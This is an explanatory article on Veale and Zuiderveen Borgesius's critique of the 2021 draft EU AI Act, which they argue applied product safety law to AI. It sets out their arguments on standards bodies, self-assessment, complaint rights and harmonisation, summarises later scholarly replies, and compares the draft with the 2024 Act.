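# Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's critique of the EU AI Act as product safety law

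## The 2021 proposal and the product safety rules behind it

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), by Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, is a legal article in *Computer Law Review International* (volume 22, issue 4, pages 97–112) about the European Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 for a law on artificial intelligence (the Draft Act). Veale was then a lecturer in digital rights at University College London, and Zuiderveen Borgesius was a professor at Radboud University in the Netherlands. They argued that the Commission had assembled the Draft Act from parts that fit together poorly, mainly product safety rules from the 1980s. Under that approach, they said, private standards bodies with no experience of fundamental rights would in practice write the rules, and companies would check their own compliance. They also argued that the people affected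 by AI systems would have no way to complain, and that the law could stop EU countries from protecting them better.

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then amend and adopt them. For the AI Act, this took until 2024. Much of the wording in the Commission's 2021 proposal came from a 2008 decision on products such as toys and lifts, so the article is hard to follow without some idea of how the EU regulates those products.

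### How a toy trampoline reaches the market

EU product laws once spelled out technical details. Deli-Vidács (2024), in *The Blue Guide*, a Commission presentation on product rules, traces the move away from this "Old Approach". Under the "New Approach" of 1985, legislators set only broad "essential requirements" and left the details to technical standards. In 2008 the EU added common rules on testing, approving testing firms and policing the market, creating the New Legislative Framework (NLF). New market surveillance rules followed in 2019.

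A company that wants to sell a toy trampoline starts from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/48/EC* (2009), the Toy Directive. (A new regulation will replace it, but according to the European Commission it will apply only from August 2030.) The Directive's essential requirements are short. Toys must not endanger the health or safety of users or bystanders when used in an intended or foreseeable way, taking into account how children behave. For "activity toys", which include trampolines, manufacturers must reduce the risk of falls, impacts and trapped limbs or clothing as far as possible, and any surface children play on must bear their load. The Directive does not specify which trampolines need a safety net or how much impact the padding must absorb.

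Those details come from a harmonised standard, a technical document that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Three private organisations write these standards. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, describe CEN as the generalist, CENELEC as the body for electrical engineering and ETSI as the one for information and communications. In July 2009 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the Toy Directive. The one for trampolines is EN 71-14, which CEN revised in 2018 because more companies had begun to sell trampolines set into the ground. The Commission and CEN checked the new text against the original request, and the Commission then published the standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, through *Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/1254* (2019).

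The standard is far more specific than the law. The 2025 edition, which iTeh Standards previews in *Safety of toys* (2025), sorts trampolines by size. A "mini" trampoline has a frame less than 1.5 metres across and is for users weighing up to 25 kilograms, while a "medium" one measures less than 2.5 metres and is for users up to 50 kilograms. Medium and large above-ground models must have a safety enclosure. A model level with the ground may instead have a soft surface extending one metre from the edge of the jumping area. The standard also includes test methods for the impact strength of the padding, the stability of the frame and the stretch of the mat.

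EN 71-14 is voluntary, but if a manufacturer follows it, authorities must presume that the trampoline meets the essential requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity depends on the Commission's notice in the Official Journal, so CEN cannot create it alone. After CEN issued its 2025 edition, the Estonian standards body, EVS, withdrew the 2018 edition from its catalogue, but EVS's entry for that edition carries a note that it keeps the presumption until the Official Journal publishes an amendment.

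The next step is conformity assessment, the check before sale that a product meets the essential requirements. The manufacturer first analyses the toy's hazards, including mechanical, chemical and fire hazards. If it has applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements, it can do the rest of the check alone. The law calls this self-assessment "internal control". If suitable standards do not exist, or the manufacturer has followed them only in part, a notified body must examine the toy. For example, the 2025 edition of EN 71-14 does not cover trampolines with a basketball hoop, so a company that sells one must either apply other standards that cover all the trampoline's hazards or have a notified body examine it.

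A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has approved for this work and reported ("notified") to the Commission. Most are private certification firms, and the manufacturer chooses which one to hire. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite the large German and Austrian TÜV groups and the Dutch Liftinstituut, which certifies lifts. The Toy Directive bars notified bodies from tying the pay of senior managers and assessors to the number of assessments carried out or their results.

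Once the assessment is done, the manufacturer draws up a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the trampoline and keeps the paperwork for ten years. The manufacturer, not a public authority, awards the CE mark, and by doing so declares that the product complies and takes full responsibility for its compliance. The company can then sell the trampoline throughout the EU. Member states may not obstruct the sale of a toy that complies with the Directive, so a government that wants stricter rules on nets cannot impose them on compliant trampolines from elsewhere.

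Public authorities act mainly after sales have begun, when each member state's market surveillance authorities police products on the market. If they have good reason to believe that a trampoline is dangerous, they evaluate it, and if it breaks the rules, they order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the company does not act, they can restrict or ban sales in their own country, and they must tell the Commission and the other member states, including whether the fault lies in the toy or in the standard. A member state or the Commission can object to a weak standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the standard's reference in the Official Journal, which limits or ends the presumption.

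### Why the manufacturer does the checking

The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), a set of model provisions for later product laws, gives the reason for this division of labour. A manufacturer knows its design and production process in detail, so it is "best placed to carry out the complete conformity assessment procedure". Legislators can still require more outside scrutiny for riskier products. They choose from the Decision's assessment procedures, which range from light to strict, according to the level of risk and the level of safety they want.

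They can also choose not to use the model. The European Parliament and Council list food, chemicals and medicines among the fields that already have their own comprehensive systems. A public authority such as the European Medicines Agency assesses the medicine itself, and the company may sell it only after approval. A trampoline that follows the standard, by contrast, can be sold and used without an official checking it first.

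### How the Draft Act applied the model to AI

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. The Commission based nearly all of the Draft Act on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to align national laws so that its internal market works better. It based the limits on police use of biometric identification on Article 16, which covers data protection. According to a European Parliament summary, the proposal's aims include AI systems that are safe and respect fundamental rights, legal certainty for investors, and a single market without national fragmentation. According to de Graaf and Veldt (2022), in *The AI Act and Its Impact on Product Safety, Contracts and Liability*, the proposal also aimed at maximum harmonisation, which bars member states from adding stricter rules of their own in the same field.

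The Draft Act sorted AI systems into four levels of risk:

- Unacceptable risk. The Commission proposed to ban two kinds of manipulative system that cause or are likely to cause physical or psychological harm, the scoring of people's trustworthiness by or for public authorities where it leads to unfair treatment, and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places.
- High risk. These systems would have to meet essential requirements, on the NLF model.
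- Limited risk. People would have to learn that they were dealing with a chatbot, that a system was reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits, or that a realistic image, recording or video was artificial.
- Minimal risk. Everything else would carry no new duties, only encouragement to sign up to voluntary codes of conduct.

An AI system could count as high-risk if it was a product covered by existing EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, in fields such as machinery, lifts, toys and medical devices. De Graaf and Veldt point out that this applied only if the product already needed an assessment by an outside body, not if the manufacturer could assess it alone.

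Other systems would be high-risk because of their use. An annex listed specific uses within eight areas: biometric identification and categorisation; critical infrastructure; education and training; employment and the management of workers; access to essential services and benefits; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and the administration of justice and democracy. The Commission could add uses within these areas, unless Parliament or the Council vetoed the change, but it could not add new areas.

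Under the Draft Act, a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants would be the provider, the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Most of the duties would fall on this firm. It would need a quality management system that includes a process for managing risks throughout the software's life. Its training data would have to be relevant, representative, and sufficiently complete and free of errors for the purpose. The software would have to keep logs, allow people to oversee it effectively, and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The firm would also have to write instructions for its customers, prepare detailed technical documentation that would be available to regulators but not the public, and enter the system in a public EU database.

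In the Draft Act, the employer who buys the software is the "user" ("deployer" in the final law). The employer would have to follow the instructions, monitor the system and tell the provider about new risks or malfunctions, while the job applicant has no role in this chain. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that earlier NLF laws had placed no obligations on users after installation or first use, so even these few duties were new.

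The rest of the procedure is much like the one for the trampoline. The Commission was expected to ask CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards, which it hoped to have in 2024 or 2025. The Draft Act does not mention either body by name. A provider that followed the standards would have the presumption of conformity. If there were no suitable standards, the Commission could adopt its own detailed rules, called common specifications. The provider of the hiring software would then check its own quality management system, technical documentation and plan for monitoring the product after sale, and affix the CE mark.

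The Draft Act was less strict than the Toy Directive about outside assessment. A toymaker that does not follow the harmonised standards must go to a notified body, whereas a provider of hiring software could assess itself against the essential requirements without following any standards. Of the eight areas, only biometric systems might need a notified body, and their providers could also assess themselves once standards or common specifications covered those systems. AI inside a product such as a medical device would go through the outside assessment that the product already required.

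Market surveillance authorities would enforce the rules. For AI in regulated products, these would be the authorities already in charge of the product, and for AI used by the police, they would be the data protection authorities. They could demand information and take systems off the market. Breaches of the bans or the data quality rules could lead to fines of up to €30 million or 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The maximum fines for other breaches would be lower.

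### Physical injury and harm to rights

The Toy Directive and the Draft Act differ in what they are meant to prevent. Harm in the Toy Directive means physical injury or other damage to health, and de Graaf and Veldt write that product safety law in general is concerned with death, injury and damage to property. The Draft Act also covered harm to fundamental rights, the basic legal entitlements set out in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression, a fair trial and freedom from discrimination. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and the member states when they apply EU law. Other laws apply some of these rights between private parties, such as an employer and a job applicant.

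Hiring software can violate such a right without hurting anyone physically. Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that showed bias against women, a case de Graaf and Veldt cite from a 2018 news report. Such bias need not be deliberate. Suppose a program marks down applicants with gaps in their work history, and more women than men have such gaps. Women will then score lower on average, even though the program does not use sex as an input. EU law treats this as indirect discrimination, which is unlawful unless the employer can show that the criterion is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim.

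Injuries from a trampoline are easier to notice than discrimination by a program that ranks job applicants. When a child falls off a trampoline, the child and the parents know about it, but a rejected applicant sees only the rejection and would need to know how the program treated many other people to suspect discrimination. Trampolines are also easier to test. A laboratory can strike the padding with a weight and compare the result with a limit, and the result will be much the same for every trampoline of that model. Whether a ranking program discriminates depends on who applies, what the job is, and a legal judgement about justification, so the same software may be lawful at one employer and unlawful at another.

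A provider can hardly detect that its software disadvantages an ethnic minority unless it knows which applicants belong to one, but the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts the use of such data. The Commission therefore included an exemption allowing providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

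## What Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the Draft Act was sensible to set stricter rules for riskier systems, ban some practices outright and list high-risk systems in a public database. But they doubted that product safety law could protect fundamental rights in the way the Commission promised. They gave four arguments, about standards, self-assessment, enforcement and national law.

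They also criticised the bans and the transparency duties. The ban on manipulative systems required both an intention to distort someone's behaviour and likely physical or psychological harm to an individual. It would therefore miss harm that builds up gradually, and few vendors would admit to such an intention. As an alternative to the harm test, they pointed to Canadian privacy law, which lets companies use personal data only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The limits on biometric identification covered only live use by the police and left European companies free to sell the same systems abroad. The duty to tell people about emotion recognition seemed to add nothing to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already requires such notice when a system processes personal data.

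### Standards and the people who write them

Providers may legally ignore the harmonised standards and interpret the essential requirements themselves, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that few will. The requirements are often too general to apply directly, and following a standard is cheaper and safer because it brings the presumption of conformity. The Draft Act's article on risk management also required providers who didn't follow the relevant standards to take them into account, though the articles on data and human oversight did not. If nearly all providers follow the standards, CEN and CENELEC effectively make the rules.

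The evidence for this comes from other products. Schepel (2013), in *The New Approach to the New Approach*, wrote that proving conformity without a harmonised standard is in practice "prohibitively expensive and complicated". The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, took a similar view of a German standard in *Fra.bo* (2012). Fra.bo, an Italian company, made copper fittings for the water industry. A private German association, the DVGW, set the standard for such fittings and certified them, and German rules presumed that certified fittings were good enough. The DVGW then added a test that required fittings to withstand 3,000 hours in boiling water. Fra.bo did not produce satisfactory results and lost its certificate.

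German law let the company prove the quality of its fittings another way, but the Court found this "of little or no practical use", according to European Law Blog's *Case C-171/11 Horizontal Effect of Article 34 TFEU* (2012). Almost all German customers bought certified fittings. The Court held that the DVGW controlled access to the German market in practice, so the EU's rules on the free movement of goods applied to it even though it was a private body.

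AI providers would be in a somewhat different position from Fra.bo, whose customers wanted one particular certificate. A provider of hiring software could assess itself whether or not it followed the standards. If it departed from them, it would lose legal certainty but would not face an outside examination. It was a prediction that providers would follow the standards anyway, but a plausible one, because few companies would want to defend before a regulator their own view of when training data are representative enough.

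Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also doubt that the people affected by AI will be well represented in setting its standards. Consumer organisations with small budgets have long struggled to follow the work of standards bodies. The paper quotes two legal scholars, Andrew McGee and Stephen Weatherill, who warned in 1990 that the New Approach might serve consumers badly for structural reasons. EU law requires the standards bodies to encourage consumer, environmental and social groups to participate, but most people affected by AI have no experience of standardisation and may have no organisation that represents them at EU level. Reading a standard usually costs a few hundred euros. In 2021 the Commission had not yet requested the AI standards, so Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius were inferring from other sectors how the work would go.

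Who takes part in writing standards matters because standards contain value judgements. Even a purely technical safety standard sets how much risk is acceptable. A standard for hiring software might have to specify how large a gap between men's and women's scores a provider may tolerate, which is a legal and political question as much as a technical one.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also argued that the European Parliament could not veto a standard, and this is settled law. As Schepel explains, the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation lets Parliament or a member state object to a standard, and a committee of national representatives then gives an opinion. Before the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, it must take "utmost account" of that opinion but can depart from it. After publication, the opinion binds the Commission. Objections were rare under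 the earlier rules. The Commission reported seven in 2009 and 2010, and four of them led it to restrict or withdraw the presumption of conformity.

### Whether the EU may delegate such choices

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that the Draft Act might plant a "constitutional bomb" under the New Legislative Framework (NLF), because the Court of Justice had limited the delegation of public power in *Meroni* (1958). In the 1950s, scrap iron was scarce in the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, and imported scrap was expensive. All steel companies had to share the extra cost, and private agencies in Brussels set each company's contribution. Two Italian companies, both called Meroni, did not pay, and the Community's executive, the High Authority, ordered them to. In *Meroni Behind the Scenes*, Patrin (2021) found from the court file that Meroni had accused a few big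 companies of dominating the market at the expense of small ones, and that the big companies largely ran the agencies.

The Court annulled the orders. It held that the High Authority could delegate only "clearly defined executive powers", whose use courts can strictly review against objective criteria. It could not delegate discretion, because doing so "brings about an actual transfer of responsibility" (quoted in Patrin, 2021, a working paper on the same case).

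Lawyers long argued that the NLF complied with the *Meroni* rule because harmonised standards were private and voluntary. On this view, the EU delegates nothing if CEN offers a method that companies can ignore. *Fra.bo* weakened that defence because the Court considered a standard's practical effect, even though the standard was formally voluntary. If courts review standards bodies because they decide what can be sold, it is harder to argue that these bodies hold no public power, and their choices look like the discretion that *Meroni* forbids the EU to delegate. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the Draft Act made the problem more visible because it asked these bodies to deal with fundamental rights.

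*Meroni* is still good law, but the Court has applied it with some flexibility. When the United Kingdom challenged the power of ESMA, the EU's financial markets agency, to ban or restrict short-selling, the Court's 2014 judgment confirmed the *Meroni* rule and found ESMA's power limited enough to satisfy it. *Fra.bo* concerned trade in goods and a national association, the DVGW, to which the Commission had delegated nothing. Schepel called the ruling "a fairly limited proposition" but saw no good reason why its logic should not extend to CEN.

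The 2016 ruling in *James Elliott*, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius do not cite, is more relevant. The Court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that it can therefore interpret them, as RENFORCE Blog (2017) reports. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* reads the ruling more narrowly, as concerning only the Court's power to answer questions from national courts. None of these cases held that harmonised standards are an unlawful delegation, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote only of a risk that a court would do so.

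The Commission could also defend itself by pointing to the 2012 regulation, which requires it to publish a standard's reference if the standard satisfies the legal requirements. This implies that the Commission checks the standard first, and if the check is thorough, it has kept the final say. In Schepel's view, this also makes publication a decision that companies can challenge in court. But Schepel doubted that the Commission had the technical resources to defend such decisions, and expected many lawsuits from manufacturers whose products a standard excludes. Those lawsuits might do little for people affected by an AI system. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius did not suggest another body to write the rules.

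### Providers who check themselves

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius based their argument about self-assessment mostly on a close reading of the Draft Act. The draft devoted pages to notified bodies for AI, but among the listed uses only biometric systems would need an outside assessment, and only until standards or common specifications existed. If police, immigration or asylum authorities were to use the system, a public authority would carry out that assessment, which is unusual in NLF laws. The Commission hoped to have the standards before the law began to apply. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that if they were ready by then, the new notified bodies might never have any work.

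Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius were also concerned that, without notified bodies, regulators would know less about what AI providers were doing. Political scientists who study certification have found that these bodies also explain rules to companies, pass on know-how and tell regulators how the rules work in practice. But Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that outsiders know little about the work of notified bodies, partly because the bodies often outsource it, and that the feedback they give regulators can serve to make audits cheaper and less rigorous. They did not compare the safety record of products that companies assess themselves with that of products that notified bodies examine, so they showed that outside checks would be rare, but not how much harm such checks would prevent.

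Self-assessment would also affect employers who buy hiring software. The Draft Act required providers to build systems that people can oversee, but employers only had to follow the provider's instructions. A provider willing to take a legal risk could write instructions that required little oversight, and an employer who followed them would not be liable. A version of the proposal that leaked in early 2021 would have required providers to specify measures that let staff overrule the system without fear of negative consequences, and users to adopt those measures. The published proposal let users decide how to organise oversight.

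### Complaints and the authorities that would handle them

Once a system was on the market, the authorities would hear about problems mainly from providers, which would have to report risks and breaches, rather than from the people affected. The GDPR lets people complain to a data protection authority about the use of their data and go to court if the authority fails to deal with the complaint. Non-profit groups can act for them. The Draft Act contained no such rights. It also gave people no right to sue a provider or employer for breaking the Act's rules, although a national court hearing a damages claim might take the standards into account.

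This describes the text accurately, but affected people would still have had some recourse. General EU law requires market surveillance authorities to have procedures for following up complaints and to consider complaints when they decide what to check. An applicant could complain to the authority but could not force it to investigate. The applicant would also keep any rights under the GDPR and discrimination law, but these do not cover some breaches of the Draft Act, such as missing technical documentation.

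Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought complaints mattered because regulators are often reluctant to confront powerful technology companies. They cited the case of Max Schrems, an Austrian activist whose complaint about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States led the Court of Justice to strike down the EU decision that allowed them. Under the Draft Act, only those with duties under the law, such as companies, could challenge a regulator's decisions, so people affected by an AI system could not contest a regulator's failure to act.

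They therefore predicted even weaker enforcement than under the GDPR, which they said already suffered from "inaction and paralysis". The GDPR's record supports only part of that inference. Complaints have led to important rulings, but the right to complain has not been enough to make authorities act.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed to the EU Timber Regulation, a product law outside the NLF covering companies that sell timber, as a model for improvement. It says the authority must accept "substantiated concerns" from civil society groups and others, and should "endeavour" to check the companies concerned. This is weaker than the GDPR's right to complain, because the authority only has to try to carry out a check. A similar rule in the AI Act would at least have given outsiders a recognised way to start an investigation.

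The public database would have helped journalists and campaigners find grounds for complaint. Providers of most listed high-risk systems would have to upload the instructions for use, which would show how a system was meant to operate. A company that built hiring software for its own use would have to register it too. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius welcomed this but expected companies to resist it in court as a threat to trade secrets. They also thought the database would achieve much less without a right to complain.

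Another difficulty was the range of work that market surveillance authorities would have under the Draft Act. They would have to look for undisclosed synthetic content on social networks, assess manipulative practices by any professional user and examine how governments use AI in welfare systems. Their existing powers let them compel an online marketplace to help stop the sale of a dangerous product, but it was unclear whether they could make a social network identify someone who had posted a fake video. Unlike data protection authorities, they also need not be independent of the government, which matters when the system under examination belongs to a ministry.

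In its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), the European Commission estimated that enforcement would require 1 to 25 full-time posts per member state, depending on existing structures, or 27 to 675 posts across the 27 countries. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called this "dangerously optimistic" and noted that the larger data protection authorities have hundreds of staff each. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the Commission was counting additions to existing authorities while they were counting the entire staff of an authority. Still, at the lower end of the range, one person would have to cover everything from hiring software to welfare systems.

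### National rules and the "cliff edge"

The last argument depends on the difference between what the Draft Act covered and what it regulated. Article 1 of the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), the Draft Act itself, introduces harmonised rules for the marketing and use of all "artificial intelligence systems", not only risky ones. The definition included statistical and logic-based techniques, so it captured features of most software. But most of the duties applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission estimated at 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications.

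In a field that EU law fully harmonises, member states must set aside conflicting national rules. If that field was all AI, they might lose the power to regulate the 85 to 95 per cent of AI systems for which the Draft Act required almost nothing. The opening recital, which EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* reproduces, also suggests this broad scope, since it refers to preventing member states from restricting the development and marketing of AI. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found this unusual for an NLF law, because such laws normally vary the strictness of the assessment according to risk and do not usually harmonise areas in which they impose no requirements.

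Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius considered the law on marketing AI systems fairly clear. A country that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of AI systems on sale, or to require that disabled people can use them, would have to rely on narrow treaty exceptions and obtain the Commission's approval. They thought the law on using AI systems was uncertain, and turned to *Philip Morris*, a 2016 case about tobacco.

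The EU's Tobacco Products Directive set rules for cigarette packaging and allowed member states to add "further requirements" to standardise it. Tobacco companies challenged the United Kingdom's plan to implement the Directive. They argued that this clause let member states go beyond the EU's rules on every aspect of packaging, and that Article 114, the treaty's internal market power, did not permit such a law. The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed that the clause, read this way, would be incompatible with Article 114. But the wording was ambiguous, and where a law has two possible readings the Court prefers the one that fits the treaty. It therefore held that member states could add rules only on aspects of packaging that the Directive had not harmonised, such as colour. The Court could identify such aspects because the Directive covered only "certain" aspects of labelling and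 packaging and referred elsewhere to matters it did not regulate.

The Draft Act had no comparable wording for AI as a whole. It preserved users' other duties under national law only for high-risk systems. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius feared that France might have to set aside its existing transparency rules for public-sector algorithms where those rules applied to lower-risk systems.

The principle in *Philip Morris* is settled, but its application to the Draft Act was a prediction. The Court had also said that the EU may harmonise a field in stages, and had interpreted the tobacco law in a way that kept it valid. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius acknowledged that a court could read the Draft Act as harmonising the use of AI only through its transparency rules, which would leave other rules on use to member states. In *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a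 collection of member states' comments on the proposal, at least one government also called the division of powers between the EU and its members unclear.

Even on the more generous reading, companies could challenge national limits on AI use as barriers to trade, and the country would have to show that they were justified and proportionate. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius conceded that this risk exists without any AI law. They took it seriously because the Court had already applied free movement law against trade unions' collective action in *Viking* and *Laval*, and AI that manages workers raises similar conflicts.

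Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius accepted that common rules make sense for high-risk systems, because 27 different sets of complex requirements would be a real burden. They objected to the "cliff edge" beyond those systems, where the rules would drop from many to almost none and countries could not safely fill the gap. If a government found a harmful use outside the eight listed areas, the Commission could not add it to the high-risk list, and the government might not be allowed to act alone. They therefore concluded that the Draft Act might do more to deregulate AI than to regulate it. That conclusion depends on the broad reading of the Draft Act's scope, which legislators could still rule out by changing the text.

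## Replies to the critique and the changes in the 2024 Act

The European Commission argued for the product safety model in its *Explanatory Memorandum*, which accompanied the Draft Act in April 2021, three months before Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's article first appeared. The memorandum covers several of the points they raised. Legal scholars later responded to the article or took up the same question, and by 2024 Parliament and the Council had rewritten many of the provisions the article had criticised.

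### The Commission's case

Gabriele Mazzini, a Commission lawyer who helped draft the proposal, explained its purpose to Euralarm, a trade association for fire safety and security companies. In the interview, which in-security.eu published as *Artificial Intelligence Act*, he said the overall aim was consistent rules across the EU. He said product safety law was a familiar tool for that purpose and also suited AI inside products such as medical devices, because the manufacturer would not need a separate procedure.

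The Commission proposed letting providers of the other high-risk systems, such as hiring software, check their own compliance. In a recital of the Draft Act, it explained that professional certifiers had more experience with product safety and that these systems posed different kinds of risk, so it was appropriate to limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". It added in the memorandum that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop and that notified bodies would need time to build capacity. A firm that tests trampoline padding may not know how to tell whether a ranking program discriminates, and its certificate could give employers false confidence.

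The Draft Act also let the Commission later require assessment by notified bodies in the other seven listed areas. It would first have to consider how well self-assessment had prevented harm and whether enough notified bodies were available. This power, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius don't discuss, weakens their suggestion that the new notified bodies might never have any work. But the Commission didn't have to use it, and certifiers can hardly gain experience with rights if the law doesn't require providers to use them.

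The argument that certifiers knew too little about fundamental rights to check hiring software also applies to CEN and CENELEC. These standards bodies have the same background, so it is hard to see why they knew enough to write the rules for such software. The Commission replied that providers could choose other technical solutions, and that the requirements drew on ethics guidelines that more than 350 organisations had tested. This is some reassurance about the requirements, but it does not settle who should decide how much bias is acceptable.

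The argument also does not rule out approval by a public authority, as with medicines. The memorandum's options range from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI, but they differ mainly in how many systems they cover, and none involves licensing by a public authority. The Commission did report some support for its choice. More than half of the respondents who expressed a view on enforcement in its 2020 consultation favoured self-assessment combined with checks after sale. Support was strongest among business associations, whose members would benefit most from avoiding an outside examination.

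The Commission argued that the Draft Act did not need to create new remedies because it would add to data protection and equality law without replacing either. Documentation and logs would make violations easier to trace. Authorities that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, could demand the documentation and ask a market surveillance authority to organise tests of the system. This is a good answer to the charge that product safety officials would be left to judge discrimination alone. It helps individuals less, because they could not demand the documents themselves. The Commission's current web page on the law, *AI Act*, calls the protection in existing legislation "insufficient" because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, for example in hiring.

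### The people missing from the draft

Before the article appeared, others had noticed that the Draft Act did not mention the people affected by AI systems. On 18 June 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion calling this omission a "blind spot". They also wanted outside assessment to be the general rule for high-risk systems. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite the opinion to support their own objection.

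Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, reviewed the article in October 2021 for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend work they admire. The review is favourable, as one would expect there, but Kaminski complained mainly that the article spent too little time on individuals and communities. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had treated the lack of complaint rights mainly as a design fault, because complaints push reluctant regulators to act. Kaminski wrote that the absence of individual rights was "more shocking" for readers used to the GDPR.

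The difference affects what would count as a remedy. If complaints matter because they make regulators act, a well-funded regulator that investigates on its own initiative might work as well, but it would not if people are owed a way to contest decisions about them. Kaminski also wondered whether other EU laws might already fill the gap, as the Commission maintained.

In 2025, Kaminski and Selbst found that the final Act still contained "no individual right of redress". They consider the role of the Court of Justice less clear than under the GDPR, because the institutions that enforce the AI Act deal with products on the market and do not hear cases about rights. Under the GDPR, national courts can refer questions to the Court. They accept that people may be able to rely on some of the AI Act's provisions directly in national courts.

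Cserne, Ducato and Živković, three legal scholars at the University of Aberdeen, also used the article in their response to the Commission, *Commentary to the Commission's proposal for the "AI Act"*. They cited it on the mixture of trade and rights, on harm that builds up over time and on the sale of banned systems abroad. They too worried that member states might lose the power to regulate lower-risk AI. But they welcomed the decision to build on product safety law and proposed fixes to the text. One was to judge manipulative systems by their likely effects, as EU consumer law does with misleading advertising, so that authorities would not have to prove intent.

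### Product safety and fundamental rights in one law

The legal scholars Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit address the same question without reviewing the article. In their 2022 working paper, *The EU AI Act*, they called the proposal a "medley" of product safety and fundamental rights protection. In a 2025 article in *Common Market Law Review*, they describe the final Act as a hybrid that could fail if it does not account for the structural differences between the two traditions.

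The "pacing problem" is that technology tends to change faster than law. Product safety law addresses this by leaving details to standards, which are easier to revise than legislation. This works less well for rights, because courts decide what counts as discrimination, often case by case, and a standards committee cannot update the courts' rulings.

A "regulatory lens" is the legal category through which lawmakers view a technology, and it influences which problems they notice. If they view hiring software as a product, they see something a provider can fix before sale. But a violation can also come from how an employer uses the software, such as by setting the cut-off score too high or ignoring staff who question a ranking. Kaminski and Selbst similarly write that the Act treats AI systems as products rather than as bureaucratic processes.

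"Path dependence" means that institutions tend to keep working as they did before. An authority that has spent decades taking dangerous goods off the market has staff, procedures and contacts suited to that job, and a new statute does not change them immediately.

Almada and Petit think that officials and legislators can still deal with these problems when they apply the Act and write future laws. Their diagnosis is close to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's, but they do not conclude that the combination makes little sense. In *The Artificial Intelligence Act*, Sousa e Silva (2024) is more favourable, judging the final Act's framework adequate and balanced, though too complex.

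### The two texts compared

According to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, the final Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The table compares the 2021 proposal with the Act as adopted in 2024 and leaves out the 2026 amendments.

| Objection | Draft Act (2021) | Final Act (2024) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private bodies write rules that affect rights | Commission may adopt common specifications if it finds standards insufficient or sees a rights concern (Art. 41) | Commission may do so only after a request for standards has failed, and if no standard is published or expected soon (Art. 41) | Unmet |
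| Providers check themselves | Self-assessment for all listed areas except some biometric systems (Art. 43) | Same rule (Art. 43); providers may also decide that a listed system is not high-risk (Art. 6(3)) | Unmet |
| Users need only follow instructions | Users organise oversight as they see fit, within the provider's instructions (Art. 29) | Deployers must assign competent, trained staff with authority (Art. 26); some must assess effects on rights (Art. 27) | Partly met |
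| Authorities lack independence and knowledge of rights | Authorities must be objective and impartial (Art. 59); rights bodies may see documents and request tests (Art. 64) | Authorities must also act independently (Art. 70); rights bodies keep their powers (Art. 77) | Partly met |
| Affected people cannot complain or go to court | No such rights | Anyone may complain (Art. 85); affected people may ask for an explanation (Art. 86) | Partly met |
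| Groups cannot act for affected people | No such right | Consumer bodies may bring collective actions (Art. 110) | Partly met |
| Countries cannot protect people better | No general exception | Countries may protect workers better (Art. 2(11)) | Partly met |
| The ban on manipulation requires intention | Applies if a system is used "in order to" distort behaviour (Art. 5) | Applies if distortion is the aim or the effect (Art. 5) | Met |

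The final Act gives the Commission less freedom to adopt common specifications than the draft did. They are "an exceptional fall back solution", according to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under the European Commission's *Article 41*, the Commission must first ask a standards body for a standard. It can adopt specifications if the body refuses, misses the deadline, departs from the request or gives too little attention to fundamental rights. Even then, it may do so only if no reference to a standard covering the requirements has been published in the Official Journal and none is expected within a reasonable period. So if the Commission thinks a standard neglects rights, it must decline to publish a reference to the standard before it can adopt specifications. If it later publishes a reference to a suitable standard, it must repeal them.

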